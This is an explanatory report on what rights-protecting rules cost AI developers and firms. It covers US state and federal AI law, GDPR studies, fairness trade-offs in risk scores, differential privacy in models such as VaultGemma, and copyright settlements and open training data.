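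The Centre also doubts that looser rules would help European firms in particular, because foreign companies dominate the market and would also benefit. This is a fair objection to the claim that deregulation will close the gap with the United States, but a weaker one to the claim that small European firms need relief, since the fixed costs in the example above fall mostly on them.

### The American fight over state laws

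American developers often object more to having to follow many state laws than to any one of them. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that Google or Microsoft could absorb the cost of 50 sets of rules, while small laboratories and universities would have to divert money from research to lawyers. It cites the RAISE Act as an example, but that bill's $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all of these smaller developers. The argument is stronger against laws that apply to every business that uses AI.

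The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends mostly on how much the laws differ. Suppose a developer spends $500,000 to comply with one state's law. If nine other states copy it closely and each requires $10,000 of extra work, the total is $590,000. If each of the nine instead uses its own definitions and tests, and compliance costs another $200,000 per state, the total is $2.3 million. New York's decision to bring its law closer to California's therefore removed part of the problem without any action by Congress.

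Supporters of a single national rule want federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That November, House Republicans considered attaching pre-emption to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). In December President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot override state laws by itself, and OpenAI, which favours uniform national rules, had acknowledged in March 2025 that pre-emption "will require an act of Congress", as the National Law Review noted. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a national framework that would override state laws,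 according to WLF (2026), a free-market legal group. Congress had not passed any such law by early December.

How much developers save from federal pre-emption depends on whether anything replaces the state laws. If Congress blocks those laws and puts nothing in their place, developers save the full cost of complying with them, but the public loses the protection they gave. If Congress replaces them with an equally strong national law, developers save only the cost of duplication. People often cite figures for the cost of a patchwork of state laws to argue for blocking them without a replacement, but those figures support replacing them with an equally strong national law.

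Law professor David Rubenstein argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* (Just Security, 23 November 2026) that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. In another article, quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Call for State Regulation of AI*, he calls America's decentralized system "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure". If he is right, duplication is partly insurance, because when an industry wins over one regulator, others can still act. A study that counts only the cost of duplication would miss this benefit.

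Nine days later, the same site published the opposing case. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress, not the states, must control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. Rubenstein's position depends on Congress failing to act, so the two sides mainly disagree about who should govern AI until Congress acts, which could take a long time. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that members of the Congress elected in November want strict rules but would have to get them past a president who prefers light ones.

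AI companies do not simply favour one level of government. Stan (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategist has described the state-by-state route as "reverse federalism", while the company's president helps to fund a political group that wants to pre-empt state laws (*AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*).

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A law can impose costs and still reduce safety if it covers the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how with a mathematical model of two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it into a product, such as a medical chatbot. In the simplest version they play in this order:

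1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the technology to safety level a, at a cost of a².
4. The specialist raises it to a final level b, at a cost of (b − a)².
5. Customers pay an amount equal to b, because they value safety.

Suppose the companies split revenue equally. Without regulation, the generalist raises safety to 0.25, because any further increase would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason. The product's safety reaches 0.50, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

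Now the regulator requires the specialist alone to meet a minimum safety level of 0.49, which is slightly below the product's current level. The generalist can then spend nothing on safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference to sell the product at all. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product's safety falls to 0.49. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety in this way, by up to a quarter. A minimum of 0.50 or more cannot reduce safety, because the product would then have to be at least as safe as before.

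Rules for both companies have the opposite effect. If the law requires the generalist to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5² = 0.25, more than without regulation. Without the law, the companies could not rely on a promise to reach these levels, because once the generalist had reached 0.5, the specialist could earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, which would leave the generalist with 0.125.

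Laufer and colleagues proved that a weak enough rule for the specialist alone can backfire under any split of the revenue that gives each company a share. They also solved 49,686 games in which companies choose performance as well as safety, and again found some rules that backfire and others that benefit everyone.

The model shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. It assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly, that companies always comply and that customers pay for safety. If customers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, companies have less reason to exceed the minimum, so a weak rule would displace less voluntary effort. The model also includes only one generalist. In a real market, a specialist could switch to a rival generalist whose AI model needed less safety work, which would discourage the first generalist from cutting its own safety work.

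The danger is greatest for policies that regulate how people use AI but require little of those who build the models. The AI Act covers both the generalists who build models and the specialists who apply them, but the Omnibus postponed duties mainly for specialists. Until December 2027, Europe is therefore closer to regulating only generalists. In Laufer and colleagues' example with three specialists, regulating only the generalist made all three products slightly safer, but regulating both sides improved the least safe product more.

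## What privacy law did to firms and new products

The AI Act's main duties are too new for economists to measure their effects on firms, but the GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. Economists have more to measure with the GDPR than with any other conflict between rights and innovation, because the law had a fixed starting date and covered nearly every industry, and good records of apps, websites and investment already existed.

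The GDPR applies to organisations in the EU and to foreign ones that offer goods or services to people there. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, including an email address. A firm needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, to use this data, and should collect no more than it needs. People can ask to see, correct, delete or transfer their data. Firms must keep the data secure, record how they use it and report breaches promptly. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

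Two features of the law make its effects harder to isolate. The EU adopted it in April 2016, so firms had two years to react before it applied. It also applies to firms outside Europe, so they are an imperfect comparison group.

### Apps that disappeared and apps that never appeared

Google's Play Store had about 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a million during 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019 and attributed the loss to the GDPR. Around 600,000 apps disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect, compared with the usual 100,000. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

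The study has no real comparison group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but the rates for developers in India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea and Taiwan ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues infer that the law affected developers everywhere, but the same figures would appear if the law had little to do with the disappearances.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, argue that Google removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and it then cleared out old ones for the first time in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018 and another half a million by the end of April, before the GDPR applied. A further 750,000 went between 19 May and October. Most of the clues fit both explanations:

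| Evidence | Fits the GDPR? | Fits Google's clean-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Many exits came just after the law took effect | Yes | Yes, but so did many before it |
| Apps that asked for sensitive data left more often (29.7% against 15.6% in one quarter) | Yes | Yes, since Google removed such apps if they had no privacy policy |
| Apps that left had received few updates | Yes | Yes |
| Non-European developers lost as many apps | Only if the law affected them as much | Yes |
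| Apple's store had no similar drop | Poorly | Yes |

The GDPR led developers to withdraw some apps, but the claim that it removed a third of all apps is not reliable enough to repeat. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

The evidence on new apps is stronger, because their number also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up did not apply. In both stores the fall began before May 2018, which may be because developers were preparing for the law or because the app market was maturing. Without a comparison group unaffected by the law, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

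The number of apps that disappeared is also a poor measure of harm to users, because those apps had only about 3.3% of all usage, and some of the apps Google removed were probably copies of paid apps with trackers added. The new apps that were never released probably matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, and it would have barely changed if the law had deterred only worthless apps.

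Few studies put a value on the privacy gained, but Janßen and colleagues tried. They estimated that, in the long run, having fewer apps to choose from would cost each user $28.74 a year. On the other side, the average app went from 1.42 requests for sensitive data to 1.32. People use about 45 apps, and earlier research valued the avoidance of one such request at between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. The gain is therefore between

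45 × 0.10 × $0.25 ≈ $1.13 and 45 × 0.10 × $2.50 = $11.25.

On these figures, the law did more harm than good to app users, but the $28.74 loss depends on the assumption that developers cannot predict at all which apps will succeed. If they can predict a little, as the data on successful apps suggest, the loss falls from 32% of the apps' value to users to 17.5%, or about $16 per user. Janßen and colleagues also put little weight on their dollar figures because they had no good way to measure how users respond to prices. The privacy estimate leaves out better security and the right to have data deleted.

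The privacy gain may still have been small. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found limited change in third-party tracking, in which companies other than the app's maker collect data on what users do. If the gain was small, many users got less protection than the law promised, while cautious developers paid for legal advice.

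### Investment in start-ups

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used a better comparison group in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021). They compared venture capital deals (purchases of shares in young firms) in Europe, the United States and the rest of the world from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, reports in its summary, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), that the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States after the law took effect. The fall was about 31% for firms that rely heavily on data and 30.3% for firms up to three years old. The larger fall among data-reliant firms supports the claim that the GDPR was responsible, because a general slowdown in Europe would not obviously have hit them hardest.

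A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that deals led by American investors fell by 20.6%. Deals led by EU investors fell by 13%, which could have been chance. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by European investors. This makes sense if the problem was uncertainty, because an investor in California would find it harder than a European one to judge whether a Berlin start-up complied with rules that courts had barely interpreted.

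In a newer version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used a stricter design. They measured the difference between data-heavy and other industries in Europe, which removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups, and then subtracted the same difference for the United States. Funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-heavy industries.

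These percentages probably overstate Europe's loss, because an American investor who drops a deal in Berlin may make one in Boston instead. A lost deal is also not always a loss to the public, since some start-ups planned to make money from data that people would not have agreed to share. None of these studies separates such firms from the rest.

Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the broad claim in Abiri (2025), *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, that investment flows towards regulated markets, "not away from them". At least up to 2019, the GDPR had the opposite effect on American venture capital.

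### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors often receive visitors' personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular sites throughout 2018, browsing as if from France. One week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, mainly Google and Facebook, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

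By the end of the year, both changes had disappeared overall. In advertising, which regulators watched most closely, the number of links was still 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher. The study compares sites before and after the law without a clean control group, so its first-week figures are the most reliable. Vendor use had been growing for years, so even though it was back to its old level by December, it may still have been lower than it would have been without the law.

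The rebound could mean that sites had learned to comply cheaply, or that they had stopped trying to comply. Johnson and colleagues give reasons to suspect that they had stopped trying. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and many sites sent data to vendors before visitors had agreed. If sites rebounded because nobody was enforcing the law, the rebound is poor evidence that protecting privacy costs little.

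Other studies of online business found no effect, or some benefit. Ran Zhuo and colleagues (2021) compared networks inside and outside the GDPR's reach and found no short-run change in their agreements to exchange internet traffic. This test is weak because vendors' data makes up little of the total traffic. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that some consumers opted out of tracking but those who remained became more valuable to advertisers, which offset part of the loss. People who used to delete their tracking files could now opt out, which was simpler, so the remaining data was cleaner. Miguel Godinho de Matos and Idris Adjerid (2022) found that a large telecom company could target its marketing better after it asked customers for consent as the GDPR requires.

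### What established firms paid

Most of this research concerns digital businesses, but the GDPR also covers factories and shops. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used records from a large cloud computing provider to compare 37,304 firms that used data centres only in Europe or only in the United States, matched by industry and earlier use. The two groups' cloud use had followed similar trends before the law. Two years after it took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and did 15% less computing.

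The GDPR is partly meant to make firms store less data, so the 26% reduction reflects compliance as well as harm. Demirer and colleagues estimated that data would have to become 22.4% more expensive, on average, for firms to behave this way. But data makes up only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing together. Multiplying the two figures suggests that this combined cost rose by about 5%, and the full model, which allows for differences among firms, gives 3.9%. Data and computing are a small part of a firm's total costs.

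| Increase caused by the GDPR | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Total running costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

Across the industries studied, this comes to €18.1 billion a year, or roughly €40 for each person in the EU. Asking whether the GDPR's protection is worth that much to an average European is more useful than asking whether the law has any cost, and people can reasonably disagree about the answer.

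The true cost is higher, because the estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, and any loss of innovation. It also covers only firms that were steady cloud customers two years before the law took effect, which helps explain how the estimated cost could be so small while venture deals fell by a quarter. An established manufacturer's running costs rise by 0.08%, but a new data company with no revenue may lose the investor it needs to start. Larger firms also faced smaller increases in the cost of data, which gives some support to Vance's complaint about small companies.

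### Whether regulation explains Europe's technology gap

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, makes the fullest case that Europe's digital rules are not to blame for its weak technology industry. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that the gap is large. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American ones for 73%. American companies invest six times as much in AI. She attributes the gap mainly to four other causes:

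- **Fragmented markets.** A start-up that succeeds in one European country still faces different laws and conditions in the next, so it grows more slowly than an American rival with one large home market.
- **Thin capital markets.** European firms find it harder to raise the large sums they need to expand.
- **Harsh bankruptcy laws.** Founders take fewer risks when failure can ruin them.
- **Migration policy.** The United States has attracted foreign engineers and founders, while the EU has no comparable policy.

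The dates favour her argument, since Amazon, Google and Facebook all started more than a decade before the GDPR applied. (Europe has had privacy rules since 1995, however, and the GDPR studies do not measure what those did.)

Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to Jia and colleagues. If the GDPR had reduced European investment by 26% for the whole decade, Europe would have reached 0.2 / 0.74 ≈ 0.27% without it. This assumption favours the law's critics, because the GDPR applied for only part of the decade. On this rough estimate, the GDPR would explain 0.07 of the 0.5 percentage point gap, or about a seventh. The long-run share could be larger if some of the start-ups that missed out on funding in 2018 would have become very large companies, but most of the gap must have other causes.

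Bradford goes further when she writes that regulating technology companies to protect rights "is not where the problem lies". If this means that such regulation does no harm, the studies of start-ups contradict it, because they found measurable damage. A law can do such damage without being the main reason for a gap between two economies, and comparing economies that differ in so many ways cannot settle how much each cause contributes.

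The causes also interact. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, while the EU has had 11. European start-ups therefore depend on American investors for large sums, and those were the investors who pulled back. If Europe had had deeper capital markets, it might have lost fewer deals under the same privacy law. That supports the version of the "false choice" claim in which good policy reduces the tradeoff, though the reform needed here is to finance rather than to privacy law.

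The GDPR replaced differing national laws with one text, which should have reduced fragmentation. But each country still has its own regulator, and companies had to prepare for any one of them to act alone. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 regulators said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, did not check users' ages and had recently suffered a data leak. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after explaining its use of data more clearly, giving Europeans a way to object to their data being used in training and adding an age check.

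Italy's suspension of ChatGPT was sudden and affected one country, which made it a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days, equivalent to about one lost day of work per programmer, and then recovered. Use of tools that bypass internet blocks rose at the same time, so many programmers had probably regained access to ChatGPT, and the recovery does not show that they could do without it.

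Even the initial drop is uncertain. In a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The suspension's effect on programmers was therefore short and uneven, while the privacy changes it brought lasted longer than the ban. But ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and a similar suspension would probably do more damage once people had built their work around such a tool.

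## What fairness, privacy and copyright rules cost a model

The GDPR studies measured how a rights law affected firms. Respecting rights can also change the model itself, because a developer may have to adjust the model's decisions, add noise during training or leave out some of the training text. As with the alignment tax, researchers can measure any loss in performance by building a model with and without these changes and comparing the two.

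### Fairness measures that conflict

Different kinds of fairness can conflict with each other, not just with accuracy, and no engineer can remove this conflict. It came to light in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the chance that a criminal defendant will be arrested again. Critics found that Black defendants who were not arrested again were more likely than white ones to have received a high score. Others replied that a given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups.

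Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a scoring method can rarely satisfy both sides. They set three conditions:

- Each score means the same thing in both groups, so that 60% of the people who score 60% have a new arrest. This is called calibration.
- People who have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups.
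- People who have no new arrest get the same average score in both groups.

Suppose a tool gives only two scores, 60% and 10%, to two groups of 100 people (the figures are invented):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 50 | 20 |
| People who score 60% | 80 | 20 |
| New arrests among them | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| People who score 10% | 20 | 80 |
| New arrests among them | 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
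| Average score, people with a new arrest | 58% | 40% |
| Average score, people without one | 42% | 15% |

The tool meets the first condition but fails the other two. A court that detained everyone with the higher score would detain 32 of the 50 people in group A who are not arrested again, but only 8 of the 80 such people in group B.

The conflict comes from the groups' base rates, the share of each group with a new arrest. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate. If μ is the base rate, p the average score of people with a new arrest and n the average score of people without one, then μ = μp + (1 − μ)n, which gives

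n = (μ / (1 − μ)) × (1 − p).

The fraction μ / (1 − μ) is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. If p is the same in both groups, n has to be four times as high in group A. Both p and n can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with p at 100% and n at zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

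The same arithmetic applies to judges who estimate risk without a computer, so banning algorithms would not help. More accurate models would ease the conflict, although nobody knows how predictable arrests can become. If p rose to 95% in both groups, n would be 5% in group A and 1.25% in group B, a gap of less than 4 points instead of 27.

Fairness and accuracy can also improve together. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes how calibrated scores can still discriminate. A lender could score applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their financial records. If Black applicants tend to live in areas with more defaults, many reliable Black borrowers would get bad scores. Using individual records would make the scores more accurate and fairer to those borrowers.

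### What equal treatment costs in accuracy

To see how much accuracy a fairer model loses in practice, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four tasks in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people:

- choosing 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, for mental health support to keep them out of jail
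- choosing which apartment buildings to inspect in San Jose, California
- choosing 10,000 students in El Salvador who are at risk of dropping out
- choosing 1,000 classroom fundraising appeals that are likely to fail without help

They measured fairness by recall, the share of those in need that a programme reaches, and accuracy by precision, the share of those chosen who are in need. Before any correction, the Kansas models had about 50% higher recall for white people than for others, and one group in El Salvador had as much as 250% higher recall than another. The team then used past data to set a different cut-off score for each group, to equalise recall without lengthening the list. When they tested the cut-offs on later data, disparities shrank greatly, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four tasks.

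The loss can be this small because the new cut-offs only swap people near the margin. Suppose a programme with 500 places replaces 50 people who each have a 40% chance of needing help with 50 who have a 38% chance. It can expect those 50 places to reach 19 people in need instead of 20, so precision falls by 0.2 points. If the replacements had only a 10% chance, precision would fall by 3 points. The four tasks therefore don't show that fairness always reduces precision this little. Results for smaller groups, such as Hispanic people in Kansas, also varied more from one period to the next.

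Separate cut-offs can also be illegal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to set them by race on employment tests. A company can instead look for a method that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity, known in US law as a "less discriminatory alternative". Such alternatives are often available in machine learning, because many models can be almost equally accurate and still treat groups differently. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Emily Black and colleagues argue that companies should therefore have a duty to search for them.

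Choosing the fairest available model is not always enough, though. In an initial test on the Kansas data, every uncorrected model had a significant disparity. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas also warn in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025) that nobody can reliably compare two models without fresh data, since one may look fairer only on the data used to build it. They conclude that the legal test should be whether a company's search was reasonable. For tasks like these, the loss of accuracy is mostly an engineering problem with workable solutions, but someone will still have to choose between fairness measures.

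### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one piece of its training data. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies already use it to analyse data, according to NIST, the American standards agency. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the formal definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. For any set of outcomes O, the training method A must satisfy

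Pr[A(D) in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) in O] + δ.

A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. If both were zero, the data could not affect the model, so the model would learn nothing. At ε = 2, one person's data can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times (e^2) as likely. Someone who began 50% sure that a document was in the training data could become at most 88% sure by studying the model. At ε = 8, that limit rises to 99.97%, which is a very weak guarantee.

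Engineers usually achieve this by changing each step of training:

1. The computer works out how each example in a batch would change the model's weights.
2. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, so that no example has much influence.
3. It averages the changes, adds random noise and updates the weights.

Training in large batches reduces the effect of the noise added to protect privacy, but it needs more computing. McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and found that, for a given amount of computing, the best model trained with this noise is typically at least ten times smaller than the best one trained without it. Extra computing sometimes barely improved the model unless the developer also had more data or accepted weaker privacy.

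### How far private models lag

Google used this research to build VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test score (%) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
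|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design and different training data. But VaultGemma used more computing power in training. It processed about 53 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), in 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, while Google trained Gemma 3 1B on about 2 trillion.

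VaultGemma fell furthest behind on trivia, and part of that loss is unavoidable. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, a post announcing the model, that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model has essentially not learned it. A model cannot answer questions about such a fact and also behave as if it had never trained on the sequence.

Privately trained models also make more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked them against the Wikipedia originals. On science topics, the originals supported 39.5% of the statements from VaultGemma, which was trained privately, and 50.4% of those from Gemma 3 1B. The figure was 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma but is about twice the size.

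Ramesh and colleagues suggest a reason. When they added privacy protection while fine-tuning another model, its predictions spread over more possible next words, which made wrong words more likely. In a medical summary, an invented fact could do more harm than a missing one.

They also tried to teach GPT-2 a few invented facts. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. That threshold probably doesn't apply to large datasets, since VaultGemma answered some trivia questions at a much stricter setting.

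Developers can use less computing by adding privacy protection only when they fine-tune an existing model, although this leaves the original training data unprotected. The loss in performance varies widely by task. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy at sorting news stories fell from 90.1% to 75.3% at ε = 3, and relaxing the guarantee to ε = 8 raised it only to 77.1%. But when Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on science articles at ε = 8, its factual score fell only from 56.1% to 53.5%.

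*LLM-CEG* (2026) reports that a small model fine-tuned on 300 sentences from patient records kept more of its general language ability with privacy protections than without them. The unprotected version had overfitted, meaning it had adapted too closely to those few sentences. Stopping its training earlier might have helped as much, so this is weak evidence that privacy protections improve models.

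The protection has limits too. Google tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation by VaultGemma. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) tested text that appears many times online, and VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of it exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. If the same information appears in five sequences, the effective ε rises from 2 to 10, so the information could make a given output up to about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely. A person whose address appears on many web pages therefore gets little formal protection.

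Differential privacy thus makes models less capable partly for mathematical reasons and partly because training methods are still underdeveloped. Those methods seem to be improving. The largest differentially private models before VaultGemma had hundreds of millions of parameters, and McKenna and colleagues found training settings that needed 5 to 100 times less computing than standard ones for similar results. But a five-year lag is still very large in AI. The GDPR does not require differential privacy, so complying with it need not cause this lag. Developers can take weaker, less demanding precautions, such as filtering personal information out of the training text, as Google did for both Gemma 2 and VaultGemma.

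### Paying for copyrighted text

A developer that wants to respect copyright can pay authors and publishers for their text or train without it. Paying costs the developer money but doesn't make the model worse, while training without the text may make it worse and earns the authors nothing.

The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He did not excuse the company's library of pirated copies, which he treated as a separate matter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about half a million books, or roughly $3,000 a book. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and the first payments were expected to go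 out in the week of 23 November, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

Anthropic paid most of the settlement because it had pirated the books, so the amount is a poor guide to the price of training data. Buying one copy of each book at $30 would have cost about $15 million, a hundredth as much, and Alsup allowed the company to train on printed books that it had bought and scanned.

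Most of the $1.5 billion is a transfer, so the authors' gain offsets Anthropic's loss. The lawyers' work is a real cost, for which the judge set aside about $101.5 million, or 7%, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. Licensing has similar costs, because someone has to find the rights holders and negotiate with them. A transfer can slow progress if small developers can't afford it, or support progress if it pays people to write material needed to train future models.

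*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported on 5 November that American courts had still not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week as *Bartz*, another judge ruled for Meta but said that the authors who sued had made the wrong arguments and that such training would often be illegal.

The first appeal ruling on AI training and fair use went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had used summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to build a rival search tool. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and that its use was not fair. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according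 to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the view of a copyright owners' group. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the law and damaged fair use. The next major test is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, calls them the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question.

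### Training without copyrighted text

If developers lose in court and can't buy licences, they will have to rely on text that anyone may use. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tested how well that works. They collected about eight terabytes of text that was either in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse. It came from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code.

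To isolate the effect of the data, the team trained identical small models on equal amounts of text from different collections. The model trained on the team's open text did best on tests of academic knowledge. The one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most of the other tests, especially those about everyday situations. Open collections contain few personal blogs, hobby pages or sports reports, which may explain the difference.

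The team then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens. It beat models with the same size and amount of training on more than half of the tests. It was far better at coding but weaker at everyday reasoning. At that scale, leaving out unlicensed text affected the model's mix of strengths more than its overall performance.

Larger models need more text than this. To train a second model on two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. Qwen3 also used far more computing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of copyright. But at roughly four bytes per token, the whole open collection holds only about two trillion tokens, an eighteenth of what Qwen3 used. Doing without copyrighted text therefore probably causes a small loss for modest models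 and a larger one for the most capable models.

More open text would narrow this gap, and so would licensing, which lets developers pay for data instead of losing it. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a model's training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. A frontier developer might be able to afford that, but a university or a start-up would probably have to rely on open text.

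## Whether competition rewards or punishes safety

Filters, privacy protection and licensed text all raise a developer's expenses or reduce its model's performance, and its rivals may decide to do without them. If customers then prefer the rivals, the result is what economists call a race to the bottom, in which each company has a reason to cut its precautions because it would lose the lead if it alone kept them.

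In a hypothetical example, two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth $100 million in profit. They share it equally if both are careful or both are careless. If only one is careless, it finishes first and takes the whole market. A careless developer has a 40% chance of an accident that wipes out its profit. The table gives expected profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
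|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| A is careless | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

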